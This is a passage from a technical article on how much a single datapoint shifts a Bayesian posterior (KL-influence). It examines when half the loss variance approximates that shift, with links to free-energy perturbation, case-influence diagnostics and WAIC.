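The first term comes from labels that disagree with the mean prediction, and it grows as the temperature falls. The second is independent of temperature and remains even if the label equals the mean prediction. For example, if datapoint a has r = 1 and v = 0.001, and datapoint b has r = 0 and v = 0.1, their approximate influences at γ = 1 are 0.002 and 0.01, so b has five times the influence of a. At γ = 0.1, a's influence rises to 0.02, twice that of b, which stays at 0.01. The exact influences change order in the same way.

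The variance ratio in the two-hypothesis coin example doesn't show this effect. The loss variance there is the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities and the squared gap between their losses. Changing the odds multiplies the variances for heads and tails by the same factor, so their ratio is 3.80 at any temperature, although the exact ratio varies with the odds. With more than two parameter settings, the variance ratio generally changes too. Anyone comparing datapoints this way therefore has to choose γ first and draw the parameters from the posterior at that temperature.

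### The same expansion in physics

Physicists use the same series to calculate differences in *free energy*, which for a system at temperature T is −T log Z in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. Greeff (2020), in *Free Energy Perturbation Theory at Low Temperature*, traces the method to a 1954 paper by Zwanzig. One simulates a simple reference system, computes how much the energy of each sampled configuration would differ in the system of interest, and uses the cumulants of that difference:

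$$\Delta F = \kappa_1 - \frac{\kappa_2}{2T} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6T^2} - \dots$$

The energy difference corresponds to the new datapoint's loss, and T corresponds to γ. Here too, the cumulants themselves depend on temperature. Greeff shows that if both systems are harmonic, meaning that energy grows quadratically with displacement from the same rest position, κₙ is proportional to Tⁿ from the second cumulant on. The powers of T then cancel, so although physicists call this a high-temperature expansion because of its powers of 1/T, it converges as well for a cold solid as for a hot one. The v² term in the regression example is independent of γ for the same reason.

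KL-influence also has a physical meaning. Changing a system's energy function takes work, and the average work minus ΔF is called the *dissipated work*. Vaikuntanathan and Jarzynski (2009), in *Dissipation and lag in irreversible processes*, prove that if the system is isolated from its surroundings during the change, the dissipated work equals the temperature times the KL divergence from the system's actual state to its new equilibrium. If the change is instantaneous, the system has no time to move and is still in its old equilibrium. Adding a datapoint corresponds to such a change, so the dissipated work is γ KL(p₀ ‖ p₁).

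For physicists to trust the second-order formula, the standard deviation of the energy differences should be of the order of the temperature (in energy units) or less, according to *Machine-learned potentials for iron oxides at extreme conditions* (2026). Correspondingly, the standard deviation of the loss should not be much above γ here. For the coin's tail, it is 0.46 at γ = 1. Greeff suggests using the second-order result and computing the third-order term to monitor convergence. The same check for KL-influence takes almost no extra computation, since the draws used to estimate the variance can also be used to estimate κ₃.

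In physics, unlike in KL-influence, the mean energy difference is usually the main term and the variance is a correction. In *Reweighting free energy profiles between universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, Majumdar, Steiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a lithium ion moving through a porous mineral with one machine-learned energy model, and wanted to convert the simulation into the result another model would give. With 601 atoms, averaging the exponentials directly produced mostly noise. The energy differences were close to Gaussian, so they tried the mean minus half the variance, which was steadier but still noisy because they could not estimate the variance accurately enough. They then used the mean alone, which came close to a full simulation with the second model. This would not work for KL-influence, because the mean cancels and dropping the variance would give every datapoint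 an influence of zero. Any error in the estimated variance therefore carries over in full to the estimated influence.

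## When the second-order truncation is accurate and when it fails

Half the loss variance equals the KL-influence if the loss has a Gaussian distribution, but it can be too high or too low for other losses. The KL-influence is the integral of (1 − t) Var_t[ℓ] over case weights t from 0 to 1, and the approximation replaces Var_t[ℓ] with the baseline variance Var₀[ℓ]. The approximation is therefore too high if the variance falls steadily as the datapoint gains weight, and too low if the variance rises steadily.

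*Variational Cumulant Expansions for Intractable Distributions* (2011) points out that truncating the cumulant series after the first-order term always gives a lower bound on the log-partition function, because the remainder is half a variance, which cannot be negative. The error after the second-order term depends on third cumulants, which can have either sign, so in general half the variance is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the KL-influence.

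### Losses with a limited range

Suppose the loss on the new datapoint varies by at most B across all the parameter settings that the baseline posterior allows. The derivative of the variance along the path is minus the third central moment:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{Var}_t[\ell] = -E_t\big[(\ell - E_t[\ell])^3\big].$$

No value of ℓ lies further than B from the mean, so this moment is at most B Var_t[ℓ] in size. The variance can therefore grow or shrink at a relative rate of at most B, which keeps it between two exponentials:

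$$\mathrm{Var}_0[\ell]\,e^{-Bt} \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}_t[\ell] \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}_0[\ell]\,e^{Bt}.$$

Multiplying by 1 − t and integrating from 0 to 1 gives

$$\mathrm{Var}_0[\ell]\,\frac{e^{-B}-1+B}{B^2} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1) \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}_0[\ell]\,\frac{e^{B}-1-B}{B^2}.$$

Both fractions approach one half as B shrinks. The table shows the two bounds divided by half the variance:

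| Range B | Lowest possible KL ÷ (Var/2) | Highest possible KL ÷ (Var/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.967 | 1.034 |
| 0.5 | 0.852 | 1.190 |
| 1 | 0.736 | 1.437 |
| 2 | 0.568 | 2.195 |
| 5 | 0.321 | 11.39 |

When the range is 0.1, half the variance is within about 3.5% of the KL-influence. If two datapoints both have ranges this small, the ratio of their variances is within about 7% of the ratio of their KL-influences. For one tail from the coin that is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, B is log 2.5, or 0.92. The bounds are 0.079 and 0.146, and the exact KL-influence is 0.101. At temperature γ, the same bounds hold with ℓ/γ in place of ℓ, so a high temperature narrows them.

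These bounds are the best possible using only B and the variance, because the KL-influence comes arbitrarily close to each of them for some losses. It is close to the lower bound when the loss is B with a tiny probability and otherwise 0, and close to the upper bound when the loss is 0 with a tiny probability and otherwise B. For large B, half the variance can overestimate the influence by a factor of roughly B/2 or underestimate it by a factor of roughly 2e^B/B², which is far larger.

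*A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (Dehaene, 2019) bounds the absolute error instead. If the logs of two unnormalised densities never differ by more than M, half the variance of the difference is within M³/6 of the KL divergence. When the two densities are p₀ and p₁, the difference is the new datapoint's loss. Subtracting the midpoint of its range makes M equal to B/2, so the error is at most B³/48, or about 0.00002 for B = 0.1. This bound does not shrink with the variance, so it is less useful for datapoints with little influence. With B = 0.1 and a loss variance of 0.0001, it allows a relative error of about 42%, compared with 3.5% for the bounds above.

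In many models, the loss is unbounded. Squared error is unbounded if predictions can be arbitrarily large, and −log p(x | θ) is unbounded if some parameter settings give x a probability arbitrarily close to zero. The range of losses across a set of posterior draws can't replace B, because a rare parameter setting outside the sample may have a much larger or smaller loss.

### Why more data helps

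For many models with unbounded losses, the approximation still becomes accurate as data accumulate. A model is *regular* if, roughly, its posterior narrows around one best-fitting parameter vector and the total loss curves upwards from there in every direction. With plenty of data, a regular model's log-partition function is, to leading order, minus the lowest total loss over all parameter settings.

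The total loss on N datapoints is N times the average loss, so giving a new datapoint the weight t adds tℓ to the total and (t/N)ℓ to the average. To leading order, K(t) = log E₀[exp(−tℓ)] therefore has the form N F(t/N), where F barely depends on N. Each derivative with respect to t adds a factor of 1/N. The derivatives of K at t = 0 are the cumulants up to sign, so κ₂ is of order 1/N, κ₃ of order 1/N², and κₙ of order 1/Nⁿ⁻¹. The ratio of the first omitted term, κ₃/6, to κ₂/2 therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

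A second derivation shows where κ₃ comes from. Let Σ be the posterior covariance, which is of order 1/N. Let g and A be the gradient and Hessian of the new datapoint's loss at the best fit, and let L be the total loss on the existing data. Then

$$\kappa_2 \approx g^{\top}\Sigma g, \qquad \kappa_3 \approx 3\,g^{\top}\Sigma A\,\Sigma g - L'''[\Sigma g, \Sigma g, \Sigma g],$$

where the last term applies the third derivative of L to the vector Σg three times. The first part of κ₃ comes from curvature in the new datapoint's loss, and the second from asymmetry in the posterior. L''' is of order N, so both parts are of order 1/N². If the new datapoint's gradient is zero at the best fit, these leading terms vanish. The variance is then of order 1/N² and the third cumulant of order 1/N³, so the relative error still falls as 1/N.

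Baldi's coin, whose heads probability can be anything from 0 to 1, shows the effect. After a − 1 heads and b − 1 tails from a uniform prior, the loss of another head has variance

$$\sum_{k=0}^{b-1}\frac{1}{(a+k)^2}.$$

| Throws so far | Half the loss variance of a head | Exact KL-influence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.307 | 63% |
| 9 heads, 9 tails | 0.0269 | 0.0256 | 5.2% |
| 99 heads, 99 tails | 0.00252 | 0.00251 | 0.5% |
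| 1 head, 17 tails | 0.297 | 0.245 | 21% |

In the balanced cases, ten times as much data cuts the error to about a tenth. The error also depends on which outcome is added. After one head and 17 tails, half the variance is 21% too high for another head but only 3.6% too high for another tail, because the data leave much more relative uncertainty about the probability of a head. As a result, the variance for a head is 101 times that for a tail, while the exact influence is 87 times as large.

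This argument does not cover most neural networks, whose loss barely changes along many directions in parameter space. Still, Frehr and colleagues measured errors below 3% in the variance ratio on small networks.

### A related result for log-concave posteriors

Dehaene's main theorem concerns a different pair of distributions, a posterior and its Laplace approximation. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem in the title is the classical result that posteriors become Gaussian as data accumulate. Dehaene wanted a version for checking the approximation on a particular dataset. The proposed measure is half the variance of the difference between the two log densities, taken over draws from the Gaussian. The Gaussian corresponds to p₀ here, and the posterior to p₁.

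The theorem has two main conditions. First, the posterior must be *log-concave*, meaning that the log of its density is a concave function, which rules out separate peaks and heavy tails. Second, Δ₃p^{3/2} must approach zero, where p is the number of parameters and Δ₃ is the largest third derivative of the negative log density after rescaling the parameters so that the Gaussian has unit variance in every direction. For N independent datapoints and a fixed number of parameters, Δ₃ falls at least as fast as 1/√N, and the KL divergence falls at least as fast as 1/N.

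Even under these conditions, the theorem does not quite prove that half the variance is the right leading term. The proof splits the KL divergence into one part for the direction of θ from the peak and another for its distance from the peak, and controls them by different methods. Dehaene describes the support for using half the variance alone as heuristic. In simulated logistic regressions with 10 to 1000 parameters and 10 to 5600 datapoints, however, half the variance was usually close to the true divergence and at worst five times too high. It also tracked the divergence on very small datasets, where a Gaussian prior dominates and the 1/N rule does not apply.

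Dehaene also gives a counterexample in which the posterior is not log-concave. The posterior is a mixture of a narrow Gaussian and an extremely wide one with the same centre. The Laplace approximation matches the narrow part and misses the wide part. Within the narrow part, the two log densities differ by almost exactly a constant, so the variance of the difference is close to zero even though the KL divergence is not. The KL divergence grows without limit as the narrow part's share of the mixture shrinks.

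Adding a datapoint can cause the same problem. Suppose parameter settings with a total posterior probability of one in a million have a loss of 0 on the new datapoint, while all the others have a loss of 20. Half the variance is 0.0002, but the KL-influence is 6.19, because the updated posterior puts 99.8% of its probability on those settings. Sampling from the original posterior would probably not reveal the problem, since 10,000 independent draws have a 99% chance of missing them all.

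### Linear regression with squared error

For linear regression, one can write down both the exact influence and the approximation. Write s² for the prediction's variance under the baseline posterior and r, as before, for the gap between the new label and the mean prediction. At γ = 1, the closed form that Frehr and colleagues prove as their Proposition 8 simplifies to

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1) = s^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+2s^2) + \frac{2s^2r^2}{1+2s^2},$$

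while half the loss variance is s⁴ + 2s²r². For a label one unit from the mean prediction, so that r² = 1, the two compare as follows:

| Prediction variance s² | Exact KL-influence | Half the loss variance | Approximate ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0197 | 0.0201 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1755 | 0.2100 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.117 | 3.000 | 2.68 |

Half the variance is always too high in this model, because the loss variance falls as the datapoint gains weight. At weight t, the variance of the prediction is s²/(1 + 2ts²) and the gap to the label is r/(1 + 2ts²). The loss variance is therefore

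$$\mathrm{Var}_t[\ell] = \frac{2s^4}{(1+2ts^2)^2} + \frac{4s^2r^2}{(1+2ts^2)^3}.$$

If r² and s² are both 1, the loss variance drops from 6 at t = 0 to 0.37 at t = 1. Using the t = 0 value throughout misses this drop.

When the prediction is very uncertain (large s²), the exact influence grows in proportion to s², but half the variance grows as s⁴. The term in r² contributes at most r² to the exact influence, because the datapoint can move the prediction no further than its label. In the approximation, this term is 2s²r², which grows without limit as s² increases.

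How small s² is depends on the amount of data per parameter. With a flat prior,

$$2s^2 = x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x,$$

where x is the new input and the rows of X are the N inputs already in the data. Statisticians call this quantity the *leverage* of x. Its average over the N existing inputs is p/N for a model with p parameters. Half the variance overstates the contribution of r² by a factor of exactly 1 + 2s², so for a typical input with a sizeable gap, the relative error is about p/N. An s² of 0.01 is typical with 50 datapoints per parameter, and an s² of 0.1 with five. So a large dataset does not by itself make the approximation accurate if the model has a comparable number of parameters.

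An input already in the data can have a leverage of at most 1, which corresponds to s² = ½. The last row of the table, with s² = 1, therefore describes an input unlike anything in the data so far. People choosing new data often most want to evaluate such inputs, but half the variance overstates influence most for these inputs.

### When errors cancel in a ratio

Errors in two variances partly cancel in their ratio if the two datapoints have the same s². For example, if s² = 0.1 for both, and r² = 1 for one and 0.25 for the other, half the variance is about 20% too high for the first and 19% too high for the second. The variance ratio is 3.50, and the exact ratio is 3.47.

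At s² = 0.1, half the variance overstates the r² term of the influence by 20% and the rest by 13%. For any two datapoints with this s², the ratio of their variances is therefore within about 6% of the ratio of their exact influences, whatever their labels. Even at s² = 1, where half the variance is 2.2 to 3 times the exact influence, the ratio for two such datapoints is off by at most a factor of 1.35.

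If s² differs between datapoints, much less of the error cancels. With r² = 1 for both, a datapoint with s² = 1 has about 57 times the influence of one with s² = 0.01, but its loss variance is about 149 times as large. The two measures can also rank datapoints differently. Suppose datapoint a has s² = 1 and r² = 0.1, and b has s² = 0.1 and r² = 4. Half the variance is 1.20 for a and 0.81 for b, but the exact influences are 0.52 and 0.68. So b shifts the posterior more, although a's loss variance is about 1.5 times as large.

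Comparing candidate labels for the same input is therefore much safer than comparing an ordinary input with an unusual one.

### Why the series can diverge

One might hope to repair these errors by keeping more cumulants. In linear regression this works only if s² is small enough. The term of order n in the series for the KL-influence is

$$(-1)^n\left[\frac{(2s^2)^n}{2n} + r^2(2s^2)^{n-1}\right],$$

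which shrinks with n if s² is below ½ and grows without limit if s² is above ½. For r² = 1, the partial sums are:

| Last cumulant included | s² = 0.1 | s² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| κ₂ | 0.2100 | 3.00 |
| κ₃ | 0.1687 | −2.33 |
| κ₄ | 0.1769 | 7.67 |
| κ₅ | 0.1752 | −11.53 |
| Exact | 0.1755 | 1.12 |

At s² = 1 the exact value is only 1.12, but the sums swing more and more widely, and some are negative, which is impossible for a KL divergence.

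The cause lies in the cumulant generating function, which for squared error is

$$\log E_0\big[e^{b\ell}\big] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-2bs^2) + \frac{b\,r^2}{1-2bs^2}.$$

The KL-influence uses b = −1, where this expression is finite for any s². But the expression has a singularity at b = 1/(2s²), where 1 − 2bs² is zero. Its power series around zero diverges at any b farther from zero than this singularity, whether b is positive or negative. If s² is above ½, the singularity is less than one unit from zero, so the series diverges at b = −1.

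At positive b, the average gives extra weight to parameter settings that fit the datapoint badly. Squared error grows quadratically, as fast as the log of a Gaussian density falls, so the average is infinite once b reaches 1/(2s²). At b = 1, the average is E₀[exp(ℓ)], which in linear regression is finite exactly when s² < ½. Frehr and colleagues assume this average is finite when they derive the variance ratio, but their exact formula doesn't need that assumption.

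The condition can also be interpreted in terms of data, because E₀[exp(ℓ)] is the ratio of partition functions for removing a copy of the datapoint instead of adding one. If s² is above ½, the existing data constrain the prediction too weakly to already contain a copy, and subtracting the datapoint's loss would leave an unnormalized posterior with an infinite integral.

More generally, for any loss that cannot be negative, the series diverges if E₀[exp(cℓ)] is infinite for some c below 1. If it is finite for every c below 1 but infinite at c = 1, the series may still converge. This happens on the first throw of Baldi's coin, where E₀[exp(ℓ)] is the average of one over the heads probability. That average is infinite under a uniform prior, but the series ½ − ⅓ + ¼ − … slowly converges to the correct 0.307. Half the variance, its first term, is still 63% too high, so convergence alone does not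 make the truncation accurate.

A finite E₀[exp(ℓ)] does not guarantee convergence either. The logarithm of E₀[exp(bℓ)] is undefined where E₀[exp(bℓ)] is zero, which can happen at complex values of b. Sao (2026), in *Ghosts of Softmax*, studies such zeros to predict which training steps are too large for a classifier. The softmax function turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, and its partition function is a sum of exponentials with positive weights. E₀[exp(bℓ)] has the same form, with posterior probabilities as the weights.

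Sao proves that the Taylor series of the log of such a sum converges at least up to a distance of π divided by the range of the exponents. For complex b, each term in the sum is an arrow in the plane whose direction depends on the loss. If the directions span less than half a turn, all the arrows point to the same side of some line, so they cannot sum to zero. The cumulant series for KL-influence therefore converges if a datapoint's loss varies by less than π under the baseline.

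If the loss takes only two values, Sao's formula for two classes gives the exact distance, √(δ² + π²)/B, where δ is the log of the ratio of their probabilities. For a tail of the two-hypothesis coin at even odds, δ is 0 and the distance is 3.4, well beyond the required 1. For a loss that is 20 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, δ is log 99 and the distance is only 0.28. This loss has a finite range, so E₀[exp(ℓ)] and all the cumulants are finite, but the partial sums are 1.98, −10.96 and 51.12, while the exact value is 0.190.

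### A reversed ranking

That rare large loss also produces a reversed ranking when compared with a Gaussian loss of variance 1. The loss that is usually 5 but occasionally 0, which also appeared in the comparison of the two KL directions, has the opposite problem:

| Datapoint | Loss under the baseline | Half the loss variance | Exact KL-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 | 1.98 | 0.190 |
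| b | Gaussian with variance 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| c | 0 with probability 0.01, otherwise 5 | 0.124 | 0.856 |

By loss variance, datapoint a appears to have about four times the influence of b, but its actual influence is 38% of b's. Ranking all three datapoints by variance gives a, b, c from most to least influential, which is the reverse of their order by exact influence.

Datapoint a could come from a model in which 1% of the plausible parameter settings are confidently wrong about one example. As the loss of those settings on the example grows, the KL-influence rises only roughly in proportion to it, while the variance rises with its square. At a loss of 200, half the variance is 198, while the exact influence is 1.99. Datapoint a is also close to the worst case for its range. With B = 20, half the variance can be at most 10.5 times the exact influence, and for datapoint a it is 10.4 times.

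An upper limit on the influence reveals this kind of error. The average of exp(−ℓ) cannot exceed its largest value, so the KL-influence is at most the mean loss minus the lowest possible loss. For datapoint a that limit is 0.2, far below the variance estimate of 1.98. The limit does not help with c, where the variance estimate is too low, but the third cumulant does. For both a and c, the third-order term is larger in size than half the variance (12.9 against 1.98, and 0.20 against 0.12). Anyone who has computed the losses for the variance can also put them into the exact formula with almost no extra computation. With enough draws to include the rare 1% in its correct proportion, this ranks all three datapoints correctly.

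## The same variance in Bayesian case-influence diagnostics

Statisticians were using the loss variance to find influential observations long before Frehr and colleagues used it to compare two candidate datapoints. They usually wanted to know which observations in the data used to fit a model its posterior depends on most. Removing each observation in turn and refitting the model measures this directly, but takes as many refits as there are observations. Estimating how fast the posterior starts to change when one observation's case weight changes slightly takes much less computation, because a single set of posterior draws provides the estimates for every observation.

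### A small change in one case weight

Millar and Stewart (2007), in *Assessment of locally influential observations in Bayesian models*, start from the full posterior, in which every observation has weight 1. For the observation under study, that is p₁ rather than p₀. Changing its weight to 1 + δ multiplies the density by exp(−δℓ), up to normalisation, so the formula for KL-influence applies with δℓ in place of ℓ:

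$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_{1+\delta}) = \log E_1\big[e^{-\delta\ell}\big] + \delta E_1[\ell] = \frac{\kappa_2}{2}\delta^2 - \frac{\kappa_3}{6}\delta^3 + \dots$$

The cumulants here are those of the loss under p₁. At δ = 0, the divergence and its slope are both zero, and the divergence's second derivative, the *curvature*, is κ₂, or Var₁[ℓ].

The variance is exact for an infinitesimal change in weight, however skewed the loss is, because the terms in κ₃ and beyond carry higher powers of δ and do not affect the curvature. Frehr and colleagues add a full unit of weight. The higher terms matter for a change that large, so half the variance is an approximation in their case.

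The two methods also take the variance at opposite ends of the path from p₀ to p₁. For the coin's tail at even odds, the difference is small: 0.210 before the tail is added to the data and 0.171 afterwards. But the loss that is 20 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0 has almost no variance once the point is added, so a diagnostic run on the finished fit would show that this observation has little influence. That is correct for removing the observation, since KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) is only 0.010.

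A likelihood raised to a power is not generally a probability model for the data, so Millar and Stewart call the reweighted distributions quasi-posteriors and give a simple condition under which they have a finite integral. In some models, though, the weight has a concrete meaning. For Gaussian observations, a weight of w divides the noise variance by w. For binomial and Poisson counts, the loss variance measures how sensitive the posterior is to a slight error in the assumed dispersion (how widely the counts scatter).

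They applied the method to a well-known dataset for simple linear regression, a nonlinear state-space model (in which a hidden quantity changes over time), and a model of yes-or-no responses with random effects (which let groups of responses differ).

Their second measure concerns predictions. It is the curvature of the KL divergence between the model's predictive densities for a future observation ỹ, and it equals

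$$\mathrm{Var}_{\tilde y}\big[E[\ell \mid \tilde y]\big].$$

This measure is the variance, over the values of ỹ that the model predicts, of the average loss on the original observation after ỹ is added to the data. It is never larger than the first measure, because the variance of an average cannot exceed the variance of the loss itself. Suppose the full posterior gives the two coin hypotheses even odds, and the observation under study is a tail. The variance of its loss is 0.210. After one more throw, its average loss would be 1.257 if the throw was a head or 0.955 if it was a tail, and the variance of that average is 0.021. A small change in the weight of the tail therefore has about a tenth as much effect on the next prediction as on the posterior, measured by KL divergence.

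### The variance as Fisher information

*Fisher information* measures how sharply a distribution changes as one of its parameters changes. It is the variance of the derivative of the log density with respect to that parameter. If the parameter is the case weight t, the derivative is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_t(\theta) = -\ell(\theta,x) + E_t[\ell],$$

and its variance is Var_t[ℓ]. The loss variance is thus the Fisher information about the case weight. van der Linde (2007), in *Local Influence on Posterior Distributions under Multiplicative Modes of Perturbation*, proves a more general result that covers any change which multiplies the posterior by some function h(θ) and renormalises it. Replacing the prior is such a change, with h the ratio of the new prior to the old one. The posterior variance of log h therefore measures sensitivity to the prior on the same scale as sensitivity to an observation.

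The logarithm appears because a case weight connects the two posteriors by a *geometric mixture*, which multiplies powers of their densities. An *additive mixture* takes a weighted average of two joint densities for data and parameters, and its Fisher information is the variance of h itself. When an observation is removed, h is proportional to exp(ℓ), which is one over the likelihood.

This version depends on the scale of h, since doubling h quadruples its variance but leaves the variance of log h unchanged. Van der Linde recommends multiplying the reciprocal of the likelihood by the probability that the model gives the observation when fitted without it. The variance of h then equals the chi-squared divergence exactly, even for complete removal, which van der Linde takes as support for preferring the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. However, the variance of exp(ℓ) can be infinite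 even when the variance of ℓ is modest, so the exact result is much less useful for unusual observations.

### Leverage and outliers

An observation can be influential because its inputs are unusual or because its outcome is. Plummer separates the two by extending leverage from linear regression to other Bayesian models. Leverage is defined using a second outcome at the same input, drawn from the model's predictions. It is the expected fall in that outcome's average loss when the outcome is added to the data. The fall equals the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the posteriors with and without the second outcome, so leverage measures the total shift expected from one more outcome at that input. For the coin at even odds, it is 0.0533 + 0.0507 = 0.104. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, it reduces to the usual leverage.

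Plummer then divides each observation's share of the total loss variance by its share of the total leverage. A high ratio indicates an outlier, an observation whose outcome moves the posterior more than expected from its inputs. For 2835 abalone, a model predicted the weight of the meat from measurements of the whole animal. One record, with very high leverage, accounted for nearly half of the total loss variance. It listed a length of 91 and a height of 226, which is almost certainly a data error. The ratio instead flagged an animal with ordinary leverage and influence but the lowest proportion of meat in the dataset.

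The method can also treat several observations as a group, using the covariances between their losses. Plummer modelled hourly bicycle rentals by non-subscribers in Washington in 2011 and grouped the hours by day. Most of the outlying days were around public holidays, but one was 27 August, when Hurricane Irene struck. The most outlying single hour was just after midnight on 2 May, when crowds gathered after the announcement of Osama bin Laden's death.

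Two similar outliers can each seem to have little influence when assessed alone, because the other one keeps the posterior in place. *Reconciling Curvature and Importance Sampling Based Procedures for Summarizing Case Influence* (Thomas, MacEachern and Peruggia, 2018) links the local approach to the older case-deletion approach. Plummer cites this work for finding such hidden clusters from the covariance matrix.

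### WAIC and the average shift

The loss variances of all the observations, added together, appear in a well-known formula for comparing models. A model's loss on its own training data is too optimistic as a guide to new data, because the same observations both fit the model and test it. Watanabe's *widely applicable information criterion* (WAIC), which *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) relates to cross-validation, corrects for this with a penalty. In terms of total loss over N observations,

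$$\mathrm{WAIC} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log E_1\big[e^{-\ell_i}\big] + p_W, \qquad p_W = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Var}_1[\ell_i],$$

where p₁ is the posterior given all the data. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) calls the penalty an effective number of parameters. In a linear model with Gaussian noise of known variance, a flat prior and plenty of data, it is close to the actual number.

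With enough data, the posterior variance of each observation's loss is about gᵢᵀΣgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of that loss at the best fit and Σ is the posterior covariance. These variances add up to the trace of ΣG, where G is the sum of the matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ. If the model is regular and describes the data correctly, G is close to the Hessian of the total loss, which is the inverse of Σ. ΣG is then close to the identity matrix, so the variances sum to about d, the number of parameters.

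So the average loss variance is about d/N, and the average KL-influence is about

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathrm{Var}_1[\ell_i]}{2} \approx \frac{d}{2N}.$$

In a regular model with 10 parameters and 1000 observations, for example, a typical observation shifts the posterior by about 0.005 nats, which gives a scale for judging a single value.

Baldi's coin has one parameter, its probability of heads. After nine heads and nine tails, the variances of the 18 losses sum to 0.97, and half their average is 0.027, compared with 0.028 for d/(2N). But the variances can differ greatly between examples. After one head and 17 tails, the single head contributes 0.59 of a total of only 0.69. The total is lower because the uniform prior still matters with so few heads.

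The sum can also differ from d if the model is wrong. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) shows that, for regular models, the sum approaches the trace of IJ⁻¹, where I is the average of ggᵀ over the true distribution of the data and J is the Hessian of the average loss. If the model is correct, I and J are equal, so the trace is d. But if the noise in a linear regression has twice the standard deviation that the model assumes, the variances sum to about 4d, and each observation moves the posterior by about four times d/(2N) on average.

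A *singular* model is one in which the Hessian is not invertible at the best fit, often because different parameter settings make the same predictions. For such models, the sum of the variances approaches 2ν, where Watanabe named ν the *singular fluctuation*. The average KL-influence is then about ν/N. In correctly specified regular models, ν is d/2, but in singular models counting parameters does not generally give ν. For example, suppose a coin's heads probability is the average of two parameters. Only the average affects the loss, so the variances sum to about 1, even though d is 2.

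More complicated singular models have no such shortcut. *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) notes that ν generally differs from the *real log canonical threshold* and that the geometrical meaning of ν is still unknown. The threshold is better understood, and it governs how a singular model's partition function behaves with a lot of data. In practice one estimates ν by computing the variance of each training example's loss over posterior draws and adding up these variances.

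*Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) compares ν to specific heat, because a variance of the log-likelihood determines how strongly the posterior responds to a change in temperature. However, that response depends on the variance of the total loss, which includes covariances between observations, while WAIC adds up the separate variances. In a regular model with a flat prior, the variance of the total loss is about d/2 while the separate variances sum to d, so the covariances must have a negative sum.

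Plummer uses this difference. The ratio of twice the variance of the total loss to the sum of the separate variances should be about 1 if the prior has little effect, and it tends to grow if the prior and the data disagree. In a model of 235 heart transplants, the ratio was 1.7 with a weak prior and rose to 2.9 as the mean of an informative prior moved away from the value the data favoured.

### Removing a point already in the data

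Removing an observation changes its weight from 1 to 0, so δ is −1. The factor exp(−ℓ) becomes exp(ℓ), and the odd cumulants change sign:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_0) = \log E_1\big[e^{\ell}\big] - E_1[\ell] = \frac{\kappa_2}{2} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6} + \frac{\kappa_4}{24} + \dots$$

For the coin's tail, half the variance under p₁ is 0.086, about 10% below the exact 0.095. Including the third cumulant gives 0.097.

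The change of sign also explains the WAIC penalty. The loss on an observation, when the model predicts it from all the others, is log E₁[exp(ℓ)]. The corresponding training loss is −log E₁[exp(−ℓ)]. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the mean and every other odd cumulant:

$$\log E_1\big[e^{\ell}\big] + \log E_1\big[e^{-\ell}\big] = \kappa_2 + \frac{\kappa_4}{12} + \dots$$

Adding the variance to the training loss therefore gives the leave-one-out loss up to a term in the fourth cumulant. According to *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, the difference between WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation shrinks faster than 1/N.

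For linear regression with known noise variance σ², Plummer compares the loss variance with the effects of removing an observation and of doubling its weight. Let h be the observation's leverage with itself included in the data, and z its residual divided by σ. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{twice the KL divergence from doubling} &= \frac{z^2h}{1+h} + h - \log(1+h),\\
\text{loss variance} &= z^2h + \frac{h^2}{2},\\
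\text{twice the KL divergence from removal} &= \frac{z^2h}{1-h} - h - \log(1-h).
\end{aligned}$$

With z = 1, these give:

| Leverage h | Doubling | Loss variance | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.105 | 0.116 |
| 0.5 | 0.428 | 0.625 | 1.193 |
| 0.9 | 0.732 | 1.305 | 10.40 |

The order is always the same, because in this model the loss variance falls as the observation gains weight. At high leverage, the variance badly understates the effect of removal. An observation with leverage near 1 almost determines part of the fit by itself, so removing it leaves that part nearly unconstrained, an effect that a tiny change in its weight does not reveal.

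Non-Bayesian statisticians have long measured the effect of removing an observation with *Cook's distance*, the suitably scaled squared change in the fitted coefficients. It also grows without limit as the leverage approaches 1. Zhu, Ibrahim and colleagues prove in *Bayesian Case Influence Measures for Statistical Models with Missing Data* that, under regularity conditions, twice the KL divergence agrees to leading order with two Bayesian versions of Cook's distance as data accumulate, one based on the posterior mode and the other on the posterior mean. This result fits the approximation gᵀΣg for the variance, because adding an observation moves the mean by about −Σg, and the squared length of that movement, scaled by Σ⁻¹, is gᵀΣg.

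Zhu and colleagues also observe that their leading-order approximations may be inaccurate for highly influential points but still make them easy to identify. By contrast, the reversed ranking of the three datapoints a, b and c came from posteriors that break the regularity conditions because they have small, separate groups of parameter settings.

Some applied work uses a fixed cut-off instead of a ranking. *Bayesian inference for scale mixtures of skew-normal linear models* (2024) counts an observation as influential if removing it gives a KL divergence above 0.223, the divergence from a fair coin to one that lands heads 80% of the time. The coin comparison makes the cut-off easy to picture, but the cut-off becomes stricter as data accumulate. With five parameters and 1000 observations, removing one observation gives an average divergence of about 0.0025, so the cut-off is about 90 times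 the average.

### When the weights become unreliable

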